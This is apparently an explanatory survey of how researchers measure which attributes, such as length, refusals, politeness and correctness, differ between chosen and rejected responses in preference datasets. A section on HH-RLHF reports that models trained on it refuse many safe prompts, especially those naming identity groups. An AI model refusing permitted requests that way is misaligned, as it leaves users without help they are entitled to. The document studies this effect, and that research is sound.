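# Measuring which attributes differ between chosen and rejected responses in preference data

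## What it means for an attribute to differ within a preference pair

Preference data consist of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a mark showing which response somebody judged better. The better response is called chosen and the other rejected. Companies that build chat assistants use these pairs to shape how their language models answer. Usually they first train a reward model, a second network that scores responses, and then adjust the language model until its responses score higher. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs.

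A preference label records which response was chosen but not why. Someone who preferred one answer about a tax form may have liked its accuracy, length, bullet points or tone, and the two answers may have differed in all four. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected a new dataset because the open preference datasets of the time did not specify what made one response more helpful than another, and a model trained on them could learn to favour long answers over useful ones. An attribute is any describable quality of a response, such as its length, politeness, factual accuracy or whether it is a refusal. Finding out why responses were chosen requires establishing, for each attribute, whether it differs between the two responses and whether that difference is associated with the choice.

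### From prompt to label

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference pair as a product of three probabilities, where A and B are the two responses and the vertical bar means "given":

Pr(prompt, A, B, label) = Pr(prompt) × Pr(A, B | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, A, B)

Someone writes a prompt, and one or more language models produce responses A and B. Each response is normally sampled, which means the model picks each next piece of text at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can yield different responses. An annotator then reads A and B and picks one.

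The response distribution, Pr(A, B | prompt), determines which preferences anyone can measure. If A and B share an outlook in every pair of a dataset, either both secular or both traditional, no one can learn from the labels which outlook the annotators prefer. The label distribution, Pr(label | prompt, A, B), determines which preferences the annotators express among the differences they were offered. Movva and colleagues call an attribute that varies within pairs a measurable preference and one that predicts the label an expressed preference. They extract both from the data with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that finds recurring differences between responses. Measurable preferences do not depend on the labels, so a team can check them before paying any annotators.

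*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one about healing taking time. If the model that supplies the candidates almost always writes the secular reply, annotators from both groups will usually choose between two secular replies, and their labels will reflect wording, length or chance.

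### Who chose, and where the responses came from

Studies of this question repeatedly use the same few datasets, which have very different response and label distributions.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes HH-RLHF, a dataset of US crowdworkers' choices between two responses, most of them from Anthropic's own 52-billion-parameter models. For the "helpful" part, the workers picked the better response. For the "harmless" part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the other response counts as preferred. The workers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The dataset includes only comparisons in which the worker expressed more than the weakest available preference, so it has no ties. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers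 only about 63% of the time, so the labels contain a good deal of noise or disagreement.

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) is a public website where visitors write their own prompts, receive answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". It had gathered over 3 million votes by 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The operators show more match-ups between models of similar performance, where the ranking is least certain (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). This probably makes the two responses in a pair closer in quality than they would be in random match-ups.

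For PRISM, 1,500 participants from 75 countries scored responses from 21 models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and researchers derive preference pairs from the scores. Up to four different models answered in the first turn of a conversation. In later turns, both responses came from the highest-scoring model, and Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, found these responses more alike in style and content, and closer in score, than first-turn responses. They also instructed every model to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings, which leaves little variation for measuring a length preference.

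Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four responses from a Llama model. In the opening turn, the model generated three of the responses together from a prompt to represent diverse values, and the fourth was its default answer.

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, rather than people, score four responses per prompt on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The responses came from models picked at random from a pool of 17, which included large and small models of the same family so that a family's characteristic style would appear in both good and bad responses. In HelpSteer, about 200 US annotators rated responses from a single 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on five attributes. They rated one response at a time, so researchers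 have to form pairs afterwards by comparing ratings.

AlpacaEval is a benchmark with fixed prompts that uses GPT-4 instead of a human judge to compare a model's response with one from a reference model (originally OpenAI's text-davinci-003). AlpacaEval's developers also collected human choices on some of the pairs. For MultiPref, the Allen Institute for AI had several human annotators, some with expertise in the subject, compare responses from a range of models.

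Movva and colleagues' comparison of PRISM and Community Alignment illustrates how much the source of the responses matters. Annotators in both projects received the same instruction to start conversations about their values. Yet the pairs in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and refusal, for instance in whether the model gives any substantive information on abortion or declines. The pairs in Community Alignment differ in content, such as whether a response offers practical steps or advice on mindset, whether it is optimistic or critical, and whether it mentions the environment. Movva and colleagues think the likely cause is how the responses were sampled. The two projects also recruited different people and used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

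### Why a constant attribute drops out

The standard way to turn pairs into a reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state it as follows, with r for the score of a response to a given prompt:

P(A chosen) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

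Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The resulting gaps correspond fairly closely to actual preference rates. Bai and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with how often crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring response. They found a close match for a reward model trained on helpfulness data alone, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident.

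Only differences in score enter the formula. Pukdee and colleagues point out that one can add any constant to r without changing a single prediction, and the same cancellation decides what happens to an attribute that does not vary. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of K attributes, with fⱼ(A) for the amount of attribute j in response A and wⱼ for its weight:

r(A) = w₁f₁(A) + w₂f₂(A) + … + w_K f_K(A)

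Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(A chosen) = σ(w · (f(A) − f(B))) = σ(w₁[f₁(A) − f₁(B)] + … + w_K[f_K(A) − f_K(B)])

If attribute j is politeness and the two responses in every pair are equally polite, then fⱼ(A) − fⱼ(B) is always zero, and each observed choice has the same probability whether wⱼ is 0, 5 or −100. Each pair contributes (1 − p) × [fⱼ(chosen) − fⱼ(rejected)] to the derivative with respect to wⱼ, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so the derivative is also zero. However many such pairs are added, the weight stays at its starting value, or shrinks to zero if the training procedure penalises large weights.

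An attribute can vary across a dataset without differing within any pair. For example, if both responses to every medical question carry a disclaimer and no other responses do, disclaimers vary only from prompt to prompt, so the pairs provide no evidence about whether people like them.

Politeness can get a weight of zero here even if the annotators care about it more than anything else, because nobody showed them a rude answer. A real reward model's score may still well change when a response turns rude, because the model is a neural network without a separate weight for each attribute. Whether and how the score changes depends on how the network generalises from attributes that did vary, and the pairs do nothing to correct a change in the wrong direction.

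Exact equality is an idealisation, but an experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to testing the practical case, where paired responses differ little on an attribute. They took the PRISM prompts and had a GPT-4o judge label each pair by one fixed value, for example by always preferring the more traditional response. When the candidate responses were sampled independently, either from one model or from PRISM's original 21, the language models fine-tuned on the pairs did barely better than chance against their untrained versions on that value. When one model wrote the candidates together, under the instruction to represent diverse values, win rates rose to around 70–90%. Only the response distribution had changed, since the prompts and the labelling rule stayed the same. On a separate set of everyday prompts, averaged over models, 15% of four-response sets contained at least one traditional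 response under ordinary sampling, compared with 60% under the diversity instruction.

The same judge labelled the pairs and scored the results, and its judgments about traditional values were correct 86% of the time on a hand-labelled test. The absolute win rates are therefore somewhat uncertain. The judge's errors are much less likely to explain the gap between the two sampling methods, since they affect both.

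### Common, differing, predictive

An attribute can be common in a dataset without differing within pairs, and it can differ within pairs without predicting the choice. Keeping these apart takes a few simple measures:

- Coverage is the share of pairs in which the attribute applies and favours one response over the other.
- The win rate when differing is the share of those pairs in which the annotator chose the response with more of the attribute.
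- The win-loss margin is the share of all pairs in which the chosen response has more of the attribute, minus the share in which it has less.

An invented dataset contains 1,000 preference pairs. In 600 of them, one response has more headings than the other, and annotators chose the one with more headings 330 times. In 30 pairs, one response admits uncertainty more than the other, and annotators chose that response 24 times. All 2,000 responses are equally polite.

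| Attribute | Pairs that differ | Wins / losses | Coverage | Win rate when differing | Standard error | Win-loss margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 600 | 330 / 270 | 60% | 55% | 2 points | +6 points |
| Admitted uncertainty | 30 | 24 / 6 | 3% | 80% | 7 points | +1.8 points |
| Politeness | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0% | undefined | undefined | 0 |

The standard error of a win rate q is √(q(1 − q)/n), where n is the number of pairs that differ in the attribute. A range of two standard errors either side runs from about 51% to 59% for headings and from about 65% to 95% for admitted uncertainty. Both ranges lie above 50%, but if four of the 24 wins for admitted uncertainty had been losses, its win rate would be 67% and its range would reach down to 50%. Dataset size quickly becomes the main constraint when an attribute is rare.

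Politeness is by far the most common attribute here, but it never differs within a pair because every chosen and every rejected response is polite. With no differing pairs to count, its win rate is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, not 50%. An analyst who reports this as "no preference" is making an unsupported claim, since no pair compares a polite response with an impolite one.

Whether headings or admitted uncertainty matters more depends on the use. The margin equals coverage × (2 × win rate − 1), so it is larger for attributes that differ often. Half the margin is the accuracy gained over chance by a rule that picks the response with more of the attribute and guesses at random when the two are equal. This rule gets 53% of labels right for headings and 50.9% for uncertainty, so headings are more useful for reproducing the labels. A Bradley–Terry model with one attribute, scored as simply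 more or less, ranks them the other way because its weight is the logarithm of wins over losses, which is 0.20 for headings and 1.39 for admitted uncertainty. A language model trained to raise such a score would gain about seven times as much from admitting uncertainty once as from adding headings, even though very few of the original pairs differed in admitted uncertainty.

Real datasets also contain attributes that often differ within a pair but barely predict which response is chosen. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that making the answer depend on the user's own preferences and circumstances, a feature with a prevalence of 12%, was associated with a change in win rate of about 1 point after adjusting for length. An emphasis on sustainability, with a prevalence of 13%, was associated with a 34-point drop. Neither figure shows that the attribute caused the choice. Headings,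 for example, tend to come with longer answers, so a raw win rate for headings includes any effect of length.

All of these numbers depend on what counts as a difference. Nearly every pair differs in length by at least one word, so the coverage of length is close to 100% if one word is enough, but much lower if the longer response must be at least a fifth longer. Coarse rating scales can hide small differences in an attribute, possibly in every pair. HelpSteer's annotators gave whole-number ratings from 0 to 4, so two responses that differ somewhat in correctness can both receive a 3.

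## Counts of what chosen and rejected responses contain

The easiest way to compare chosen and rejected responses is to run a program over them, because nobody has to judge the pairs. A few lines of code can count words, headings or phrases such as "I'm sorry", and existing classifiers can score toxicity or label the topic. The results depend heavily on whether the program compares the two responses within each pair or averages the chosen and rejected responses separately.

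### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues calculated how often the chosen response was the longer one in three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains answers from the Stack Exchange forums, labeled by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, and the labels come from the instructions it received, such as an instruction to be unhelpful. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on each dataset and measured how its scores correlated with length across eight responses to the same prompt.

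| Dataset | Longer response chosen | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

The last two columns describe reward models trained after the researchers removed pairs so that, at each difference in length, the longer response was chosen about as often as it was rejected.

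Choosing the longer response matches the WebGPT labels only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models' confidence stayed low on most pairs during training, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response. So a small imbalance in the labels can strongly affect what a reward model learns if the other differences between responses are harder to learn. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation on WebGPT, along with most of the model's accuracy, but did not remove the correlation on RLCD.

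They also trained language models using only a score for how close each response came to a target length, with no learned reward. On WebGPT prompts, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a model trained on the learned reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models, and any bias they had towards long answers could explain only part of these results, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won just 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

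### Equal averages, different pairs

In HH-RLHF, chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones on average. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports a mean of 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones, with medians of 739 and 716. These figures probably include the prompt, which is the same on both sides. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) counts prompts and replies separately, in tokens (words or pieces of words, each about four characters long in English). The average prompt, including earlier turns of the conversation, has 155 tokens, the chosen reply 73 and the rejected reply 70. The chosen reply is therefore about 300 characters long, or about 900 with the prompt. Including the prompt makes the 16-character gap look smaller, because 16 characters is under 2% of the conversation but about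 5% of the reply.

Averaging over the whole dataset also obscures a difference between its two parts. Chehbouni and colleagues give separate counts for the helpful part, and subtracting these from the totals gives approximate figures for the harmless part:

| Part of HH-RLHF (training set) | Pairs | Chosen reply, tokens | Rejected reply, tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 118,263 | 84.7 | 76.5 | +8.2 |
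| Harmless (by subtraction) | 42,537 | about 39 | about 50 | about −11 |
| Both | 160,800 | 72.7 | 69.6 | +3.1 |

The chosen reply is longer on average than the rejected one when people wanted help, and shorter when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. These differences largely cancel when the two parts are combined, because the helpful part has almost three times as many pairs.

Even within one part, the average gap does not show how often the longer response won. Suppose the chosen response is 10 words longer in nine pairs out of ten and 90 words shorter in the tenth. The average lengths are then equal, but always picking the longer response would be right nine times out of ten. The averages would also be equal if both responses in every pair had the same length, or if the chosen one were 200 words longer in half the pairs and 200 words shorter in the other half. Telling these cases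 apart requires the gap in each pair. Regressions that control for length while testing other attributes need it too. For the same reason, nobody can convert the 16-character gap into a percentage comparable with those of Singhal and colleagues.

### Refusals, toxicity and tone

Averages are somewhat more informative about attributes that a response either has or lacks, such as being a refusal. Pairs in which both responses refuse add equally to both refusal rates, so the rate among chosen responses minus the rate among rejected ones equals the share of pairs in which only the chosen response refuses minus the share in which only the rejected one does. If the rates are equal, refusals won as often as they lost. But the rates don't show how many pairs had exactly one refusal, or whether the annotators' choice depended on the prompt.

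For example, suppose that in 1,000 pairs, 30% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected responses are refusals. If both responses are refusals in the same 300 pairs, the labels contain no information about refusals. But the rates would also be equal if annotators chose a refusal over an answer in 300 pairs with dangerous requests, and an answer over a refusal in 300 other pairs with ordinary questions. In that case, the annotators had a firm and consistent view of when a model should refuse.

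Oprea and Bâra report refusal rates of around 72–73% for both chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF and conclude that refusing does not distinguish the two. These rates are hard to believe, and they do not explain how they detected refusals. Only about 26% of the pairs come from the harmless part. Even if every response there were a refusal, more than 60% of responses in the helpful part, where people asked about things like cooking and history, would also have to be refusals. More likely, the detector matched words that also occur in ordinary answers, or it searched the whole conversation, including the prompt that both responses share. Searching the shared text would also make the two rates more similar. The result is therefore weak evidence that annotators were indifferent to refusals. Movva and colleagues found a preference against them in Chatbot Arena.

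The other counts by Oprea and Bâra show the same near-equality:

- They measured the similarity in meaning between each response and its prompt (not between the two responses) by turning both texts into vectors. Similarity mostly fell around 0.75–0.85 on both sides. If the response text included the prompt here too, high and nearly equal values are what one would expect.
- Toxicity scores from Detoxify, a classifier for abusive language, were close to zero for most responses in a sample. Rejected responses had more of the rare high scores.
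- A tone classifier found slightly more joy and love among chosen responses and slightly more anger among rejected ones.
- Being chosen had a correlation of about 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with the number of politeness markers.

These correlations pool all the responses instead of comparing the two in each pair, so politeness could have a correlation near zero only because few pairs differed in it.

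Oprea and Bâra then gave a reward model length, toxicity, refusal and similarity as extra inputs. Pairwise accuracy rose from 72% to 83% with all four, and to 74% with the refusal indicator alone. They suggest that features with little effect individually become useful in combination, which fits the example above, where refusals are good or bad depending on the request. An 11-point gain is still surprising, since the reward model already had the text used to compute the features, and the result would be worth replicating before anyone relies on it.

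### What the "harmless" responses are

Counting phrases or abusive words says little about whether a response is actually safe. Chehbouni and colleagues read a random 10% of the chosen conversations in the harmless part of HH-RLHF, about 4,200 in all, and sorted them into three groups:

- In 11.8%, the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- In 44.5%, the reply was harmless only because the model failed. It misunderstood, repeated the question, asked for more information or produced nonsense.
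- In 43.7%, the conversation was harmful, for instance because the model answered the dangerous question or expressed a hateful opinion.

One person labelled each conversation. When the researchers labelled 400 conversations a second time, agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), though the overall shares barely changed. They labelled whole conversations rather than just the final replies, so some of the harm may be in earlier turns that the chosen and rejected versions share. Still, the figures make it hard to assume that chosen responses are harmless, since the less bad of two bad responses was still marked as chosen.

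Chehbouni and colleagues did not publish the same breakdown for rejected responses, so the 44.5% does not show that annotators preferred failed replies to harmful ones. That is still a natural explanation, and it fits with the chosen replies being shorter in this part of the data.

The prompts also matter, even though both responses in a pair share the same one. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part's prompts, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpful part's. To see whether models learn this pattern, the researchers trained three small language models on HH-RLHF and tested them on prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. GPT-2 refused 34% of these after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. On safe prompts about particular groups, it refused 92% of those containing "African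 American" and 20% of those containing "older".

Removing every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts from 34% to 23% in GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% in OPT, but refusals rose slightly in Pythia, from 16% to 17%. A model can learn from the comparisons which kind of response is chosen for which kind of prompt. Some of the effect may also come from imitation, because the researchers trained each model to imitate the chosen responses before training it on the comparisons. Imitation teaches a model whatever the chosen responses contain, including things that were equally common in the rejected ones.

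The refusal test relied on phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it could also count confused replies as refusals. After training on the full dataset, "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs, often in replies that claimed not to understand the question.

### Values that are common on both sides

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, set out to count human values instead of words. They searched nine journals in philosophy and related fields for work on human values and grouped what they found into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF:

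| Value | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Information seeking (for immediate practical use) | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge (for deeper understanding) | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

The researchers agreed well on a trial set of 200 (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.85). They used the labels to train a classifier, which they ran on all the chosen and rejected responses in the dataset. The classifier was right in 84% of the 500 decisions checked.

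Obi and colleagues conclude that the data are heavy on information and light on social and civic values. That describes what the conversations are about, but measuring what annotators prefer requires comparing chosen responses with rejected ones. For example, if 70 of 100 chosen responses offer practical information and 70 of the 100 rejected responses do too, the win-loss margin is zero. If 90 of the rejected responses do, annotators chose against it on balance.

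In HH-RLHF, the classifier assigned labels to chosen and rejected conversations at almost identical rates. It assigned wisdom and knowledge to 33.84% of chosen conversations and 33.71% of rejected ones, information seeking to 31.71% and 31.82%, and justice and rights to 1.76% of both. Using the 0.13-point difference in wisdom and knowledge to pick the chosen conversation would improve accuracy over guessing by less than 0.1 percentage points.

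The method makes this close match likely. Many of the categories depend mainly on what the user asked. One conversation counts as well-being because the user wants to lose ten pounds, and any sensible answer would probably get the same label. The classifier also had a limit of 128 tokens, which is less than the length of the average HH-RLHF prompt. If it kept the beginning of each conversation, as such classifiers usually do, it often received the same text for the chosen and rejected versions. The close match therefore does not show that annotators were indifferent to these values. The study's other two datasets don't allow a comparison of chosen and rejected responses, because Obi and colleagues classified only the first answer in each WebGPT pair, whether or not it had won, and one output per instruction in Alpaca GPT-4-LLM.

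### When a second scorer disagrees with the label

A reward model trained on other data can also score both responses to check whether its ranking matches the label. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for five datasets used in direct preference optimisation, a method that doesn't use a reward model in training. In UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and the general-purpose mixtures TuluDPO and ORPO, the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, possibly because errors in code are easier to spot.

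When the scorer disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong, the two responses may be nearly equivalent, or the scorer may favour something the annotators did not, such as length. Even Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed with each other less often than the scorer and the labels did. Djuhera and colleagues got broadly similar results with a second reward model, so the disagreements are less likely to come from a quirk of one scorer, though the two models may share a bias.

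The size of the score gap helps separate these explanations. In HelpSteer the gaps cluster around zero, so many of its disagreements probably involve responses of similar quality. TuluDPO, ORPO and UltraFeedback have a wider spread, with more pairs where the chosen response scores much higher. In some Code-Preference-Pairs examples, the code in both responses works identically, and the chosen version only adds comments.

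Djuhera and colleagues also built a new dataset from the five, keeping pairs in which the scorer agreed with the label and filtering further by prompt quality and task type. It was 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but a Llama model trained on it averaged 56.0 across 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0 for one trained on TuluDPO. This suggests that at least some discarded pairs were unhelpful for training. It does not show that their labels were wrong, because the filters were applied in combination and the researchers found that no single filter was enough.

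## Ratings of each response attribute by attribute

A program can count the headings in a response but can't easily tell whether the response is correct. For several datasets, people or language models scored every response on a fixed list of attributes. Subtracting one response's scores from those of the other response in a pair shows how the two differ on each attribute.

### From two sets of scores to one label

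This invented example uses UltraFeedback's four attributes, which GPT-4 scored from 1 to 5. Someone asks for a biography of a little-known painter. Response A is a page long and includes several made-up dates. Response B is two sentences long and says that little is known about her.

| | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
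| Response B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.25 |
| A − B | +2 | −2 | −2 | +3 | +0.25 |

The last row, without the average, is the pair's difference vector. To train their reward model, Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores, which makes A the chosen response. The label doesn't show that A is less truthful and less honest. Recording the gap between the averages doesn't help much, because a chosen response that was one point more helpful and otherwise equal would also lead by 0.25.

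Averaging also gives truthfulness and helpfulness equal weight. If truthfulness counted double, B would win by 3.4 to 3.2. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used unequal weights when they labelled new pairs with a reward model's attribute scores: 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence. They chose the weights that best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The weights therefore reflect that benchmark's labels and are weak evidence of what HelpSteer2's own annotators cared about.

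### How the scores were collected

HelpSteer's annotators rated overall helpfulness and four attributes meant to explain it, all from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues defined correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors, coherence as consistent and clear expression, complexity as the expertise needed to write the response, and verbosity as the amount of detail. The dataset covers about 10,000 prompts with up to four responses each. Only one annotator rated each response, so a difference between two scores may partly reflect differences in how strict the annotators were.

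HelpSteer2 has the same five scales, but at least three people rated each response, and each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other. This should make the difference between the scores more meaningful. If the helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart, two more people rated the response. Over 95% of the 10,681 prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The two responses always came from different sources, mostly NVIDIA models of various sizes and generations. People wrote 5.9% of the responses.

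For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 received a description of each score level, saw all four responses to a prompt together, and had to give a reason for each score. Cui and colleagues had given the responding models randomly chosen principles to follow, each aimed at one of the four rated attributes. These principles should make the responses differ more on those attributes than they would in ordinary use.

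MultiPref's annotators compared the two responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, as well as overall. A direct comparison shows which response has more of an attribute even when both would get the same score on a coarse scale, but not whether both are good or both are bad.

### Spread, ceilings and agreement

The two HelpSteer datasets have the most detailed published statistics. The last column shows agreement as weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

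| Attribute | Mean (standard deviation), HelpSteer | Mean (standard deviation), HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 (0.98) | 2.87 (1.27) | – | – | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 2.84 (0.99) | 2.96 (1.27) | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 3.30 (0.77) | 3.64 (0.65) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
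| Complexity | 1.44 (0.82) | 1.70 (0.70) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 (0.93) | 2.00 (0.76) | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Coherence scores are close to the top of the scale, where further improvements can't raise them. The means and standard deviations bound the share of responses with the top score of 4. If all final scores are whole numbers, 39% to 49% of HelpSteer's responses and 69% to 73% of HelpSteer2's have a 4 for coherence. At most 31% of HelpSteer2's responses then score below 4. Even if each of these were in a different pair, both responses would have a 4 in at least 37% of pairs, so their coherence ratings would not differ. The same calculation gives 31% to 54% of HelpSteer2's responses the top score for helpfulness.

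HelpSteer2 attributes the rise in coherence to stronger models, which no longer find it hard to write coherently. If so, coherence ratings will become less informative as models improve, even if people strongly dislike incoherent answers.

The ceiling also helps explain the low agreement on coherence. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when most scores are the same, so kappa can be low even if annotators rarely differ by more than a point.

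All five agreement figures were calculated after heavy filtering. In the first round of annotation, agreement was only 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. The researchers and their contractor then clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators, kept the three most similar annotations for each response, and dropped pairs where the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. They excluded about half of all annotations, so two new annotators would probably agree less than the table suggests.

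The available check on GPT-4's ratings covers overall quality. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 55–58% of the time, where chance would be 33%. These figures suggest that GPT-4 was about as good as another student at overall comparisons, but they don't measure whether it can tell a truthful response from an honest one.

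### Which attributes add information

In a regression on HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. They describe this as a comprehensive account of what makes responses helpful, but correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness). The other three attributes together add only about 0.3 percentage points. Each of their contributions was statistically significant, but with 37,120 responses even a tiny one can be.

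Coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63, so it can add this little only if it overlaps heavily with correctness. The implied correlation between coherence and correctness is roughly 0.7 to 0.8. An audit of coherence alone would find a strong association with helpfulness, but almost all of it would disappear after controlling for correctness.

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness are so closely related that the dataset has few cases for learning which one matters. Verbosity is the most independent of the four attributes. It is almost uncorrelated with helpfulness, and annotators agreed on it moderately well. Complexity is also mostly independent of helpfulness, but annotators agreed on it less.

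HelpSteer2 interprets the lower correlations for verbosity and complexity as a sign that these attributes influenced annotators less than in HelpSteer. Longer responses may also explain the drop. Responses averaged 497 characters in HelpSteer and 1,493 in HelpSteer2, and an extra detail is probably more useful in a short answer than in a long one. People may also prefer a moderate amount of detail to either extreme, which a correlation near zero would not reveal.

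Like the pooled correlations for HH-RLHF, these correlations may not hold within pairs. For example, if difficult questions get longer and less helpful answers, the correlation for verbosity could be near zero even though annotators favoured the more detailed answer in most pairs.

Training results also suggest that the additional ratings contribute little to predicting overall quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on all five HelpSteer2 attributes, which scored 92.4% on RewardBench, and another on helpfulness alone, which scored 93.0%. For UltraFeedback, by contrast, averaging the four attributes gave a somewhat better reward model than a single overall score from GPT-4, mainly because accuracy on WebGPT rose from 62.0% to 65.2%. The separate attributes may not be the cause of this improvement, because GPT-4 saw four responses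 at once when it scored the attributes and only one at a time when it gave the overall score.

### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of a response affects their score for every attribute. A rater who dislikes a response may mark it down for coherence without noticing anything incoherent. This makes the ratings correlate even when the attributes are unrelated.

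The responses themselves can produce the same correlations between attributes. A weak model may get facts wrong, write incoherently and misread the question in the same answer. Some attributes also overlap by definition. HelpSteer counts an answer that omits pertinent facts as less correct, and such an answer is usually less helpful too.

HelpSteer2's agreement figures allow a rough check on whether the raters contribute to the correlation between helpfulness and correctness. Agreement between individual annotators is 0.79 for both attributes. From this, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates that the average of three annotators' ratings should correlate with the average of three others' at 3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92. If annotators' errors on one attribute were unrelated to their errors on the other, the average ratings for helpfulness and correctness could not correlate at more than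 about 0.92, even if the two attributes were the same thing. The actual correlation is 0.94, which suggests that the errors are related.

This suggests that annotators who rated a response too generously for correctness also tended to rate it too generously for helpfulness. The margin is small, and weighted kappa only approximates the correlation that the formula requires. But filtering out disagreement probably made the annotators look more consistent than they were, so the true limit may be below 0.92. A general tendency to give high scores would produce the same pattern as a halo effect.

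*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested more directly whether people can judge attributes separately. One group of crowdworkers marked which of ten types of error each response contained, and a different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The 900 responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four models and human writers. Agreement on errors, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals.

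In some of the pairs, one response came from the same model as the other but answered a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these misplaced responses down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Neither should depend on the prompt, and the instructions had told annotators to judge facts in absolute terms. Scores for repetition, refusal and formatting, which are easy to see on the page, stayed about the same. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators formed a bad first impression and then assumed the response had other faults.

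Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each error type lowered the overall rating. Six of the ten had an effect. Refusals lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the prompt lowered it much less. Different people marked the errors and gave the overall ratings, so these associations can't be explained by one person's overall impression of a response affecting which errors they marked. The small effect of factual errors could mean that raters cared little about them or that annotators often missed them. The four error types with no measured effect each occurred in under 1% of responses, so the data contained little evidence about them.

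### Assertive wording and factual errors

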